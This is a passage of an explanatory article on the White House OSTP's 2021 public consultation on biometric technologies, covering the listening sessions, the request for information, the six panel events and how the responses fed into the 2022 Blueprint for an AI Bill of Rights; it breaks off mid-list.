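# The 2021 White House listening sessions for the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights

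## What the White House set out to do and how it asked the public

On 18 and 29 November 2021, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) held two online listening sessions on biometric technologies. These use measurements of a person's body or behaviour, such as their face, voice or walk, to identify them or infer something about them. Anyone who registered could attend and speak. The sessions were part of a year of public consultation that ended in October 2022, when OSTP published its *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022), a non-binding, 73-page white paper on the design and use of automated systems. OSTP wrote that the people it heard from "played a central role in shaping" the document. The evidence for this is uneven, because some parts of the consultation left a full public text and others left little more than a list of names.

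Congress created OSTP in 1976 to advise the president and the White House staff on science and technology. The office has a staff of roughly 150 and coordinates scientific work across the federal government, according to Scientific American's *Two Scientists Will Replace U.S. Science Adviser Eric Lander* (2022). It cannot make laws or regulations. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who advised OSTP from May 2021 to August 2022 and helped write the Blueprint, stressed in an interview with Hendrix (2022), *Unpacking the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, that OSTP could set out a vision and values, but anything binding would have to come from Congress or the regulatory agencies.

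Two officials launched the project. Eric Lander was the director of OSTP and the president's science adviser, with a seat in the cabinet. Alondra Nelson, a sociologist, was the office's first deputy director for science and society. Lander resigned on 7 February 2022, about three weeks after the deadline for written comments and with months of drafting still to go. Politico had revealed that a White House investigation found that he had violated workplace policy by mistreating staff. Axios reported that his former general counsel was among those he had bullied (*Biden science adviser Eric Lander resigns after violating workplace policy*, 2022). Nine days after the resignation, the White House named Nelson to perform the duties of director (*President Biden Announces OSTP Leadership*, 2022). She led the development of the Blueprint (Hendrix, *A Conversation with Dr. Alondra Nelson on AI and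 Democracy*, 2025).

### The Wired article of 8 October 2021

Lander and Nelson opened the consultation with an opinion piece in Wired, *Americans Need a Bill of Rights for an AI-Powered World* (2021). A coalition of civil rights, technology policy and research organisations had already written to them in July. Its letter, *Centering Civil Rights in Artificial Intelligence and Technology Policy* (2021), posted on the American Civil Liberties Union's site, urged OSTP to build the administration's commitment to equity into its AI work. Nelson later gave Stening (2023) a wider list of motives in *Renowned tech scholar and ex-Biden official talks AI hype, White House work*. She said the administration had arrived with an agenda for holding large technology companies to account, and with worries about disinformation, social media's effect on young people's mental health and surveillance by facial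 recognition.

Most of the harms in the article start with training data, the past examples from which an AI system learns. Systems work badly for people the examples leave out, so virtual assistants fail to understand Southern accents and faulty facial recognition leads to wrongful arrests. A system can also repeat past discrimination recorded in its training data. A hiring tool that learns from the profiles of a company's current employees may reject well-qualified women who apply as programmers. A mortgage system can pick up the link between some zip codes and race or poverty, even if it isn't given an applicant's race. Lander and Nelson also raised privacy (smart speakers that record children, webcams that track students during exams) and autocracies' use of AI to oppress people. They blamed the American failures on developers who chose poor data, skipped thorough audits and lacked the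 range of perspectives needed to spot problems before release.

Soon after ratifying the Constitution, Americans adopted a Bill of Rights to guard against the powerful government they had just created, and the two officials argued that in the 21st century the country needed another to guard against the powerful technologies it had created. The analogy is loose, since the original binds the government, while most of the systems in the article belong to private companies. Nelson later described it differently. She told Stening in 2023 that the framing meant "not that we need another bill of rights" but that existing rights still hold when the technology changes. The 2021 article went further and listed new laws among the options.

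Lander and Nelson said that the exact rights would require discussion, and offered four possibilities:

- a right to know when and how AI is influencing a decision that affects one's civil rights and civil liberties;
- freedom from AI that nobody has carefully audited for accuracy, bias and sufficiently representative training data;
- freedom from pervasive or discriminatory surveillance and monitoring at home, in the community and at work;
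- a right to meaningful recourse if the use of an algorithm does harm.

These four ideas were in print before OSTP had received any comments. If the public asked for something that was already in the article, its inclusion in the Blueprint is therefore weak evidence of public influence. Venkatasubramanian told Hendrix that the article "lays out the plan" and that the Blueprint was the result of it.

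The article was tentative about enforcement. It suggested that the federal government might refuse to buy software that failed to respect the rights, require its contractors to use only technologies that complied, or adopt new laws and regulations to fill gaps, and that states could do similar things. The first two options would rely on the government's purchasing power, which reaches many companies but not those that do no federal business.

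Lander and Nelson also explained in the article that OSTP would start with biometrics because the technology was widely adopted and changing fast, and because companies had begun to use it to infer people's emotional states and intentions as well as to identify them. They invited comment from specialists and from people with no technical background, including travellers asked to scan their faces before a flight and workers whose employers had given them fitness trackers. *White House proposes tech 'bill of rights'* (O'Brien, 2021), an Associated Press report, described the launch as a "fact-finding mission" and compared it with efforts in the European Union, where officials had earlier that year proposed banning some uses of AI, including real-time face scanning by governments in public spaces.

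### The request for information

The first formal channel was a request for information (RFI), a public notice in which a US agency asks for written comments. OSTP published its *Notice of Request for Information (RFI) on Public and Private Sector Uses* (2021) on the same day as the Wired article, with comments due by 15 January 2022. Anyone could email one response of up to ten pages.

The notice covered two broad uses of biometric information. One is recognition, which takes two forms. In one-to-one matching, or verification, a system checks whether a person is who they claim to be, as when a phone unlocks after matching its owner's face to the one on file. In one-to-many matching, or identification, a system searches a database to find out who an unknown person is, as when police compare a suspect's picture from a shop's camera with a collection of known faces.

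The difference affects both the number of errors and their consequences. Suppose a system wrongly matches two different people once in every 100,000 comparisons. A stranger who picks up a locked phone then has a one in 100,000 chance of opening it. A search through a million faces makes a million comparisons, so it would return about ten wrong people on average. A failed phone unlock delays its owner by a few seconds, but a wrong match in a police search can lead to an arrest.

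The other use is to infer from a person's face, voice or typing patterns whether they are attentive, tired, anxious or cheerful. OSTP observed that public attention and legislation had so far focused on facial recognition, while employers, schools, advertisers and clinics were adopting this wider set of tools. The notice's examples included voice analysis to screen job applicants for trustworthiness and software that estimates whether students are concentrating.

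That breadth was contentious. Venkatasubramanian, whom the notice named as its contact, told Hendrix that OSTP "got a lot of pushback" from people who already had a definition of biometrics and objected that the office had not used it. He thought stakeholders fight over definitions because they have a stake in what they cover. The Future of Privacy Forum, in *When is a Biometric No Longer a Biometric?*, found the same split in the written responses. Most commenters agreed on the core technologies for identifying people or verifying identity, but disagreed over whether the law should also cover tools that only detect or characterise a body, such as software for spotting skin cancer.

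Respondents could address any of six topics:

1. how organisations use, or plan to use, biometric information for recognition and inference;
2. how they test that the technology is scientifically valid, with error rates and the data behind them;
3. security, including spoofing and data leaks;
4. harms, actual or potential, such as unequal performance across demographic groups or use outside the setting for which a system was built;
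5. benefits, actual or potential, including advantages over other methods;
6. governance, from consent and data storage to audits, use as evidence in court and ways for people to contest a result.

In the RFI, OSTP requested facts about biometric technologies and existing practice in governing them. The notice did not mention a bill of rights, and it had no questions about the four proposals in Wired or what a list of rights should contain. Several of its topics, such as validation results, were ones that a vendor or research laboratory could address far more easily than a tenant or job applicant. Many respondents went beyond the questions and made recommendations, but OSTP still had to generalise from a survey of biometrics to principles for every kind of automated system.

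### The other channels and the November calendar

OSTP added the two listening sessions and six panel events in a notice of 10 November 2021, *OSTP Announces Public Events in November to Engage the American Public*. The other three channels were the RFI, a public email address and a series of private meetings.

*Listening to the American People*, OSTP's account of the consultation, describes the listening sessions as an additional effort to reach stakeholders about the RFI. Speakers had two-minute turns and could address any aspect of the use or governance of biometric technologies, which made taking part much easier than writing a submission. The Science and Technology Policy Institute (STPI), a federally funded research centre, ran the sessions for OSTP and summarised the spoken comments and written responses in Olszewski, Van Pay and colleagues' *Synopsis of Responses to OSTP's Request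 for Information* (March 2022).

The panel events were a different kind of meeting. OSTP co-hosted each with an outside organisation and invited the speakers. The subjects included consumer products, policing, housing, welfare and medicine. The public could watch and, according to the announcement, share concerns and suggestions with OSTP. All eight meetings were online and free to attend.

| Date (2021) | Time (Eastern) | Meeting | Co-host with OSTP |
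|---|---|---|---|
| Mon 15 November | 11:00 a.m.–12:15 p.m. | Panel: Consumer Rights and Protections | German Marshall Fund of the United States |
| Tue 16 November | 10:00–11:15 a.m. | Panel: The Criminal Justice System | Electronic Privacy Information Center |
| Wed 17 November | 10:00–11:15 a.m. | Panel: Equal Opportunities and Civil Justice | Joint Center for Political and Economic Studies |
| Thu 18 November | 11:00 a.m.–12:15 p.m. | Panel: Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Values | Mozilla Foundation |
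| Thu 18 November | 2:00–3:15 p.m. | Panel: Social Welfare and Development | New America |
| Thu 18 November | 4:00–6:00 p.m. | **Listening session one: biometric technologies** | None |
| Tue 23 November | 12:00–1:30 p.m. | Panel: The Healthcare System | Center for American Progress |
| Mon 29 November | 7:00–9:00 p.m. | **Listening session two: biometric technologies** | None |

The timetable was tight, with the first panel five days after the announcement and the first listening session eight days after it, late in an afternoon that also included a panel. Only the second listening session fell outside ordinary working hours on the East Coast. According to The Regulatory Review's *Algorithmic Safeguards For the People and By the People* (2022), one panelist said that unless community members are paid to take part in such discussions, only people who can afford time off work will have a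 voice in them.

People often use "listening sessions" loosely for the whole programme, including the panels. The announcement encouraged this by promising "a series of listening sessions and events" in its first sentence. Only two of the eight meetings were called listening sessions, and both were about biometrics. A statement about policing or health care made at a panel is the view of an invited speaker, so quoting it as something the White House heard at a listening session misstates both the speaker's role and the occasion. The law firm Wiley Rein's December newsletter, *White House Seeks to Develop AI Bill of Rights* (2021), distinguishes the panels from the listening sessions and confirms that both sessions took place on the planned dates.

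The two remaining channels are much harder to examine. One was the email address that Lander and Nelson had printed in the Wired article. It took comments on AI and other data-driven technologies in people's lives, and from November OSTP also invited emails about the planned bill of rights itself. This was the only channel through which anyone could write to OSTP about the whole project, not just biometrics. OSTP's account includes no count or summary of the messages.

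OSTP lists the participants from business and civil society in the private meetings, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, Color of Change and the Innocence Project, but gives no dates or minutes. It says that some of the meetings dealt specifically with the Blueprint while others gave only "useful general context", but does not identify which. Venkatasubramanian told Hendrix that government agencies were also in constant contact with OSTP during the drafting and tried out ideas from the text.

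### From "AI-Powered World" to "Blueprint"

The project changed its name, which can make the documents hard to connect. In October 2021 it was a "bill of rights for an AI-powered world", and the announcement of 10 November called it a "Bill of Rights for an Automated Society". The *Response to Request for Information (RFI)* (2022), filed on 14 January by two centres at New York University and Temple University, still used the October title and shortened it to "AI Bill of Rights". Nelson, Friedler and Fields-Meyer (2022) announced the final version, the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, on OSTP's website on 4 October 2022.

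The title used "AI" again, but the text applies to "automated systems" that could meaningfully affect people's rights, opportunities or access to critical services. Venkatasubramanian told Hendrix that OSTP wanted to avoid defining AI, because use of the label changes with fashion and organisations can adopt or drop it as it suits them. On the title, he would say only that the team "may have had one or two discussions" about it. Alex Engler, a Brookings Institution researcher who took part in the same interview and broadly supported the document, thought it was probably a communications error to promise a bill of rights and then deliver a long advisory paper.

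## The two open listening sessions and the written responses

In the STPI synopsis, Olszewski and colleagues counted 225 people who attended at least part of a two-hour listening session. Of these, 53 made 74 comments in two-minute turns.

### Who attended and who spoke

Attendees chose their own sector when they registered. The percentages below follow from STPI's counts.

| Sector | Attended | Spoke | Share of attendees who spoke |
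|---|---|---|---|
| Industry | 71 | 10 | 14% |
| Civil society and advocacy | 54 | 28 | 52% |
| Academia | 31 | 7 | 23% |
| Other (law firms, scientific societies and similar) | 27 | 3 | 11% |
| Private citizens | 25 | 4 | 16% |
| Government | 14 | 1 | 7% |
| Media | 3 | 0 | 0% |
| **Total** | **225** | **53** | **24%** |

Industry sent the most people, but only about one in seven of them spoke, while more than half of those from civil society did. As a result, advocacy groups made up 53% of the speakers despite being 24% of the audience, and their concerns dominate the oral comments. The others probably didn't stay silent for lack of time, since 74 comments of the full two minutes each would have taken only about two and a half of the four hours. Some companies may have come mainly to hear their critics, or may have preferred to reply in writing.

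Only four of the 53 speakers had registered as private citizens, although Lander and Nelson had invited people with no technical background to take part. OSTP heard far more from organisations than from individuals speaking for themselves, though advocates may know many people harmed by faulty systems, and some may have been harmed themselves. Because all the participants had chosen to come, the number who raised a concern would be a poor guide to how many Americans shared it.

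OSTP later gave an attendance figure higher than 225, "upwards of 300 participants", and did not explain the difference. It may have added the two sessions' audiences together, which would double-count anyone who attended both, but at least 75 people, a third of the total, would have had to attend both for the sum to reach 300. OSTP may instead have counted registrations. The figure of 225 is better documented because STPI broke it down by sector.

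### What the speakers said

OSTP's account refers readers to recordings of the panels and the full text of the written responses, but only to a synopsis of the listening sessions. STPI's staff took detailed notes, supplemented them with Zoom's automated transcripts, and looked for recurring themes. They merged the two sessions into one synopsis of a few pages and named no speakers. They took every statement at face value, without checking any, and wrote that "several" or "many" speakers had made a point rather than giving counts. The synopsis shows the range of opinions, but not how many people held each one or whether the afternoon and evening sessions differed.

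Facial recognition came up more often than any other technology. Many complaints were about errors. One speaker described ride-share drivers who have to scan their faces to log in and lose access to work or pay when the light is too dim. Several participants cited wrongful arrests after false matches, particularly of people of colour. Speakers at both sessions said similar errors had led to people being denied unemployment benefits. Others said that schools had used biometric tools to take attendance during remote learning, and that students the software failed to recognise could be penalised unfairly.

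Speakers also worried about software that infers emotions or mental states. One described job interviews in which software analyses candidates' facial expressions, typing and voices, and said it produces misleading evaluations, especially of people unlike those in the training data. Multiple speakers warned that such tools misjudge people with disabilities or foreign accents.

The other main group of harms would remain even if the technology were more accurate. Speakers feared that governments would use facial recognition for mass surveillance and that people would stay away from protests if cameras could identify them. They objected to monitoring prisoners and to surveilling students, which many thought made schools more like prisons. They also worried that companies would sell biometric data, or products derived from it, without people's knowledge or any chance to opt out.

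The written responses support some of these claims. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU, 2022) named three Black men, Robert Williams, Michael Oliver and Nijeer Parks, who were jailed after police in Michigan and New Jersey relied on faulty matches. It also reported that the identity-checking company ID.me had contracts with unemployment agencies in at least 27 states, and that many agencies offered no in-person alternative. The account of the ride-share drivers is harder to assess because STPI attributed it to one unnamed speaker and did not identify the company.

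### One speaker's two minutes

Ridhi Shetty, a policy counsel at the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), spoke at the first session. CDT, a non-profit that campaigns for civil liberties in the digital age, published the text of her remarks (about 360 words), so readers can compare them with STPI's summary. No other speaker's remarks appear to be online.

Shetty (2021), in *Comments from CDT's Ridhi Shetty to OSTP Listening Session on Biometric Technologies*, concentrated on disabled people, especially those who also face discrimination for other reasons. She argued that biometric systems recognise people less reliably depending on their skin colour and gender identity, and that a disability can affect the very things these systems measure, such as gestures, eye contact and speech. She then went through three settings:

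- In policing, tools that look for suspicious behaviour may lead officers to treat a mental health crisis as a threat, with fatal results for disabled Black people and others.
- In education, exam-monitoring software may accuse a disabled student of cheating because assistive technology produces unusual keystrokes or speech.
- At work, face and voice analysis can reject disabled applicants for reasons unrelated to the job, and employers use sensors to track workers' movements and health.

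Some of this is recognisable in STPI's summary of the sessions, including the wrongful arrests, the job interviews and the misjudging of disabled people. Her points about mental health crises and assistive technology are missing, although they are the most specific parts of her argument. They explain how a system that works tolerably for most people can endanger or punish someone with a disability. A summary built from recurring themes tends to lose a point that only one person makes, even a good one.

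Shetty asked for continued engagement with OSTP but did not propose a particular law or ban. She had two minutes, which left little time for remedies after she described the harms. The published version of her remarks links to an earlier article in which CDT called on Congress to halt police use of facial recognition. CDT also sent a written response, *RFI Response* (2022).

MITRE (2022), a non-profit company that runs research centres for the federal government, wrote in its response to the RFI that the sessions had helped people understand the "concerns and emotions" around biometrics but lacked the accurate and nuanced insights that policymaking requires. MITRE has long worked on biometrics for federal agencies, and its contact for the response, Duane Blackburn, had coordinated government work on the subject during eight years at OSTP. The criticism is fair as far as technical evidence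 goes, since nobody can present a validation study in two minutes. But an open session could add first-hand accounts of problems that a laboratory test of an algorithm can't reveal, such as a driver losing a day's pay or an agency having no one to call.

### The written responses

OSTP received 130 written responses to the RFI, totalling more than 1,000 pages. Organisations sent 93 of them, individuals or informal groups 33, and consortia four. STPI classified 47 as coming from industry, 38 from non-profits, 26 from academia, 12 from unaffiliated respondents, six from government and one from a labour union. Industry supplied 36% of the written responses but 19% of the speakers, while non-profits supplied 29% of the responses and 53% of the speakers. The comparison is rough because STPI inferred the respondents' sectors from what they wrote, whereas people at the sessions chose their own.

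Several respondents had a direct interest in practices that speakers had criticised. They included ID.me, Uber, the hiring-software company HireVue and Clearview AI, which sells facial recognition to police. OSTP also received responses from the attorneys general of nine states and the District of Columbia, the International Association of Chiefs of Police and the Innocence Project, which works to free wrongly convicted people. Unlike the speakers, almost all the respondents are named in OSTP's list, so readers can check who wrote what.

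The main worries in the written responses were the same as at the sessions: privacy and control over one's data, discrimination, the effect of surveillance on free speech, security, and the lack of clear limits on use. But 30 people who attended a session also sent written comments, and 13 of them had spoken, so some of the agreement comes from the same people making the same points twice.

Respondents consistently said that attempts to read emotions or predict behaviour from faces, voices or movement had no reliable scientific basis. The ACLU called many such products "snake oil". Testing specialists had a related concern about the RFI itself. Biometric Update's *Biometrics experts plead for scientific foundation to White House policy* reports that the laboratory working at the Department of Homeland Security's Maryland test facility argued that emotion analysis and identification were too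 different to share the same rules. MITRE agreed, and warned that treating them as one technology would probably lead to bad policy.

The written responses made a fuller case for the technology's benefits than the oral comments did. STPI's summary of the sessions has no section on benefits, but the RFI had asked for them. Respondents described facial recognition that helps find trafficking victims, voice checks that prevent bank fraud, and identity checks that help people with little credit history open accounts. Aid organisations use biometrics to register recipients who have lost their documents. Other respondents described wearable devices that let doctors monitor patients at home. These examples usefully balance the oral comments, and although companies had more reason than advocacy groups to describe such uses, charities and medical respondents did so too.

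Respondents also recommended practical measures such as plain-language notice when a system is in use, annual audits, error rates broken down by race and sex, and ways for people to contest mistakes. The ACLU wanted agencies to offer an easily accessible in-person alternative to biometric identity checks, which would help people who don't have a smartphone or whom the software fails to recognise. The Consumer Federation of America's *Groups Provide Input to OSTP on Uses of Biometric Technologies* (2022) describes how the federation and two other groups called for impact assessments of all biometric technologies in a joint submission.

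The consensus among respondents was limited. In their executive summary, Olszewski and colleagues listed seven principles that respondents "from all perspectives" had supported, such as giving people ownership of their data, avoiding discrimination and relying on evidence. Later in the document, they cautioned that opinions on these principles were "neither unanimous nor universal". The principles are also broad enough for people on opposing sides to support. Biometric Update's *U.S. gov't gets an earful on biometric data policy*, a trade-press report on the synopsis, described the responses as an "unambiguous message" to keep hands off people's biometric data, but many respondents had supported wider use of the technology, with suitable rules.

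### Two readings of the same accuracy tests

Both sides of the argument cited the same research by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency that tests facial recognition algorithms. The ACLU used it, along with other studies, to argue that these algorithms misidentify Black people, other people of colour, women and children markedly more often. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2022) cited it to show that the best algorithms had "undetectable" differences in false positives between racial groups and between the sexes.

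NIST published the study in December 2019. Its researchers tested 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people, all from government databases. They measured false positives, where an algorithm matches two different people, and false negatives, where it fails to match two photos of the same person. In one-to-one matching, false positives were often 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African American faces than for white ones, depending on the algorithm. Several algorithms developed in Asia had no such dramatic gap between Asian and white faces. In one-to-many searches, which the team tested on 1.6 million FBI mugshots, false positives were more common for African American women. Some algorithms avoided this problem, and the most equitable ones were also among the most accurate.

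A simple example shows why a high accuracy score doesn't settle the matter. Suppose an algorithm wrongly matches two different white people once in every 100,000 comparisons. If the rate is 100 times higher for another group, it makes one such mistake in every 1,000 comparisons. It is still right 99.9% of the time when it compares different people from that group, yet they face a hundred times the risk of a false match. (STPI's paraphrase, that the poorest algorithms were "100 times more likely to perform worse" on some groups, confuses a ratio of error rates with the chance of doing worse.)

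Both readings are correct, but about different algorithms. There was good evidence for the Chamber's point that developers can build systems with very small differences between groups, and for the ACLU's point that a buyer can't assume a system is one of them. The ACLU's point matters most in policing, where, according to responses to OSTP, most states and the federal government did not regulate the use of facial recognition at all.

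Neither reading shows how often a system goes wrong in daily use. NIST tests algorithms, not finished products, and MITRE said that results in practice also depend on the rest of the system, including the cameras, the settings and the people who check the matches. MITRE was mainly criticizing people who read too much bias into the tests, but the criticism applies equally to vendors who advertise their laboratory scores. The ACLU noted that blurred or badly lit images cause errors even in software that tests well. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* includes newer results than those from 2019, in a table dated March 2025.

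### Bans or rules for particular uses

The sharpest disagreement was over whether to stop using some of these technologies. Some speakers at the sessions called for an outright ban, or for a moratorium until the technology matured. Others, particularly from companies and trade groups, wanted policy based on evidence, not on the strong emotions that biometrics provoke. Several speakers preferred to regulate particular uses instead of the technology itself.

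The written responses were more specific. STPI listed 16 proposed bans, prohibitions and moratoria, which differ greatly in scope:

- Some would end particular uses, including mass surveillance, facial recognition that deters protest, emotion analysis, automated gender recognition and voice profiling for marketing.
- Others would keep biometrics or facial recognition out of certain hands or places, such as police forces, schools and airport security.
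- A few concern data and money. They would forbid the sale of biometric data, its collection without explicit consent, federally funded local police forces' own DNA databases, and the use of federal money by states and cities to buy facial recognition.
- The remainder would suspend use until conditions improve. Examples are a halt to federal use while discriminatory bias persists, and a moratorium on compulsory AI-enabled identity checks in education, welfare and health care.

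STPI did not record how many respondents backed each proposal. At least three of the 16 closely match recommendations in the ACLU's letter: the halt to federal use, the limit on federal money and the prohibition on local DNA databases. A long list of bans could therefore come from a few detailed submissions.

The ACLU argued that police use of facial recognition was "dangerous both when it fails and when it functions". A false match can put an innocent person in jail, and an accurate system would let the government track anyone through daily life, so the ACLU did not think better algorithms would be enough. It asked for a moratorium on federal use until Congress had authorised specific uses with adequate safeguards. It would still allow private companies to collect biometric data with notice and express consent.

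The Chamber opposed moratoriums and "blanket prohibitions". It argued that broad limits on federal use would hold back innovation and obstruct the biometric checks on departing foreign travellers that Congress had required after the 9/11 attacks. It wanted one national framework, rules proportionate to the risk of each use, and voluntary, industry-led standards. The Chamber accepted that inaccurate systems could bring people into needless contact with the police, and that accurate ones could enable intrusive tracking. Its proposal is weak on enforcement, because a voluntary standard does little to protect people whose local police force ignores it. Some respondents doubted that even binding rules would work, citing cases in which police had got around existing protections.

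The two positions are closer than the word "ban" suggests. A ban on facial recognition in schools is itself a rule for a particular use, and Biometric Update's *Industry, civil society weigh in on biometrics policy* reported that even Clearview AI proposed prohibiting the technology's use against constitutionally protected activities. The harder question is what should happen before the rules exist. Supporters of a moratorium would make agencies wait until they had shown that a use was safe and lawful. Opponents thought a halt would keep regulators from learning how to govern the technology, and some proposed supervised trials instead. The case for waiting is strongest where a mistake can deprive someone of liberty or income and they have no practical way to refuse, and much weaker for a phone that its owner chooses to unlock with their face.

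Both sides of the debate over facial recognition had formed before OSTP asked for comments. In May 2021, the Chamber and other trade associations wrote to President Biden opposing blanket moratoriums on the technology, according to the Security Industry Association's *Coalition White House Letter Opposing a Blanket Moratorium on Facial Recognition*. Biometric Update's *SIA sees trust in supporting role for avoiding biometric moratorium* reported that a coalition of 178 groups worldwide was calling for bans around the same time. While the Blueprint was still being prepared, the campaign group Fight for the Future emailed its supporters, urging them to tell the White House to ban biometric surveillance and promising that every message would add to the pressure.

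Opinion on the wider field was less settled. Stewart, Mullins and Greitens (2025) analysed the 130 written responses in *Narratives in the nascent policy subsystem of AI biometrics* and described a new policy area without established coalitions around specific preferences. They had sent OSTP one of the responses themselves. Their description fits newer tools that infer emotions and intentions better than it fits facial recognition, on which both camps had been lobbying the White House for months.

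## The six panel events

OSTP's six panels covered far more kinds of technology than its listening sessions, including software that scores defendants before trial, screens tenants and selects patients for extra medical care. Much of this software has nothing to do with biometrics. Only invited guests could speak, and a federal official moderated each panel. In New America's *Creating a Bill of Rights for Automated Society* (2021), the co-host of the social welfare panel asked viewers to email their feedback.

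Two of the moderators worked at the Federal Trade Commission, two at the Department of Labor, one at the Department of Health and Human Services and one at the White House. Unlike OSTP, some of these agencies can enforce rules. Three people who later wrote or announced the Blueprint also took part. Venkatasubramanian was a host of the social welfare panel, and Nelson opened and closed the health care panel. The Mozilla Foundation listed Sorelle Friedler, an assistant director at OSTP, as an opening speaker for the panel on democratic values.

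### The 32 panellists

The table sorts the panellists by the positions that OSTP gave for them, except for two people who could speak from direct experience.

| Panel | Researchers | Advocates and legal aid | Companies and trade bodies | Direct experience | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer rights | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Criminal justice | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Equal opportunities | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
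| Democratic values | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Social welfare | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Health care | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| **Total** | **16** | **6** | **5** | **2** | **3** |

The three people in the last column are a consultant, a data journalist and an adviser to a hospital system. A few people could go in a different column. Jennifer Wortman Vaughan, for example, is a researcher, but she works for Microsoft.

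Half the panellists were researchers and 19% were advocates, compared with 13% and 53% of the speakers at the listening sessions. The panels were therefore better suited to explaining how systems go wrong than to describing what that is like for the people affected. The two panellists who could speak from experience were Fabian Rogers, a tenant who had fought his landlord over facial recognition, and Stanley Andrisse, a medical school professor who runs an organisation called From Prison Cells to PhD. Nobody appeared as a patient, a student or a benefit claimant, and no serving police officer, landlord or tenant-screening company was there to answer the criticism.

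Microsoft, the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers and Upturn, a non-profit that works on technology and civil rights, each supplied a panellist and also answered the RFI and met privately with OSTP.

### Consumer rights and protections

Devin Willis, an FTC attorney, moderated a discussion of connected household devices, online platforms and "smart city" projects, in which local governments use sensors and software to manage streets and services. The speakers included Carl Holshouser of the technology trade group TechNet, Mariah Montgomery of the Partnership for Working Families and Jennifer Clark, a professor of city planning.

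Some panellists thought regulators could learn from urban planning. Planners have long had to balance owners' rights against the rights of people who use a place and the health and safety of the neighbours, and they have often ignored the groups with the least influence. Panellists cited smart city projects in which strict transparency requirements had given more say to residents without money or political power.

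Some also said companies need clear guidelines and a consistent environment to innovate. Various panellists wanted flexible policy that governments would revise much as developers update software. These goals are in tension because companies can't plan around rules that change as often as an app. One compromise would be to keep the principles stable and revise the technical details.

According to the German Marshall Fund's *Consumer Rights and Protections in an Automated Society*, the panel would also consider "hidden trade-offs" and whether existing legal protections work. OSTP's summary does not answer the question about existing law, which is important for deciding whether consumers need new rights.

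### Criminal justice

Chiraag Bains, a White House adviser on racial justice, moderated. The panel discussed predictive policing, in which software forecasts where crimes will happen or who will be involved, and pretrial risk assessments, which estimate how likely a defendant is to miss court or be arrested again. It also covered licence plate readers and prison communication systems.

Various panellists doubted that these tools measure or predict what their makers claim. Part of the problem is that arrest records show where police made arrests, which isn't the same as where people committed crimes. If two neighbourhoods have the same amount of drug dealing but police patrol one twice as heavily, that one will probably have more arrests. Software that learns from these records may then send even more officers there, and their arrests will seem to confirm the forecast.

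A human decision-maker is supposed to catch such mistakes, but panellists warned that people tend to defer to automated systems, even inaccurate ones, and to favour evidence that confirms what they already think. For example, a judge who has seen a high risk score may interpret the rest of the file to fit it.

According to The Regulatory Review, Sean Malinowski, a former Los Angeles chief of detectives who had moved to the University of Chicago Crime Lab, argued that automation could be fairer if people were worried about police bias and corruption, because it limits officers' discretion. That depends on the software being fairer than the officers. Software trained on records of their past arrests may repeat their old decisions and make those decisions look neutral.

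Many panellists stressed how severe the effects can be. People can lose their jobs or custody of their children, and a community under constant surveillance learns that the authorities view it with suspicion. Panellists also objected that the tools don't treat people as individuals and make little allowance for their ability to change.

Jumana Musa, who directs the Fourth Amendment Center at the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers, said that debates about which technologies to allow are "not going to ever address the underlying issues" of the criminal justice system. She thought that decriminalising mental health problems, addiction and poverty would do more for racial justice, and that policymakers should first ask whether technology could solve the problem at all. That question is most useful to an agency that has not yet bought a system. Other panellists in the series agreed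 that deeper change was necessary but said that people needed protection in the meantime. They were right, since a reform that takes ten years won't help a defendant who has a bail hearing next week.

Various panellists said that transparency was important but not enough to ensure accountability. A defendant may find out how a risk score works and still have no way to challenge it. The panel supported advisory boards and paid community input before a system is built or installed. An agency that has already signed a contract has a reason to defend its purchase. Various panellists also wanted regulation to limit the types and cost of technology that agencies can use. The event page from co-host EPIC, *Bill of Rights for an Automated Society* (2021), lists "meaningful redress of harm" among the topics, but OSTP reported no specific proposal for compensating people harmed by a system.

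### Equal opportunities and civil justice

The moderator, Jenny Yang, ran the Labor Department office that enforces anti-discrimination rules for federal contractors. OSTP's summary covers housing, education and employment. According to the Joint Center's *Advancing Equal Protections & Civil Justice in an Automated Society* (2021), panellists also discussed financial well-being. OSTP's summary omits this, even though mortgage lending was one of the main examples in Lander and Nelson's article.

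Rogers was a floor captain in the tenants' association at Atlantic Plaza Towers in New York and worked for a state senator. His fellow tenant Moran (2020) wrote in *Atlantic Plaza Towers Tenants Won a Halt to Facial Recognition* that the tenants already lived in an "over-surveilled building complex", and that data scientists had helped by explaining the technology's errors to them. The tenants got the landlord to back down by attacking his reputation online. Rogers called this a "muckraking tour" at a later city council hearing on a proposed ban, Gizmodo reported. Few tenants have the organisation or the outside help to do the same.

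At the panel, Rogers said that policymakers should not focus so much on regulating technology that they fail to fix the systems it supports. He suggested that governments create oversight boards of various community stakeholders to decide which technologies to adopt and how to use them. Such a board could easily review a city's own purchases, but it would need legal powers to stop a private landlord from using a technology.

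Tenants can easily notice facial recognition at the front door but may never see the automated background checks that landlords run on applicants. Panellists objected to the use of criminal justice data and old evictions to deny people housing, because organisations had collected the information in one setting and applied it in another. They had a similar worry about the long trail of data that students can leave at school. Various panellists said that young people should be able to reinvent themselves and that existing privacy law does too little to let them. Panellists also complained about remote exam monitoring, the tracking of students' locations and automated evaluation of teachers.

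Frida Polli, the chief executive of the hiring software company pymetrics, defended the use of algorithms in hiring. She said that employers had relied for decades on standardised tests, which often left out marginalised groups, and that an algorithm could give a more individual picture of a candidate. It is fair to compare software with the methods it would replace, but Polli had a commercial interest, and her argument that algorithms can be fairer doesn't show that any particular algorithm is fairer.

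Natasha Duarte of Upturn was on the same panel. The memo in Yu, Rieke and Duarte's *Urging the Biden Administration to Address Technology's Role in Hiring Discrimination* went to Yang, the panel's moderator, and other officials. In its *Comments on OSTP's Biometrics Technologies RFI*, Upturn argued that regulators should focus on simpler tools, such as personality tests said to measure trustworthiness. It thought that face and voice analysis in job interviews still had little practical impact. If that is right, a consultation limited to biometrics would have missed much of the problem in hiring, and the panels filled that gap.

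Various panellists thought that employers, schools and landlords were using technology to shift burdens onto workers, students and tenants. This panel also produced the longest list of remedies:

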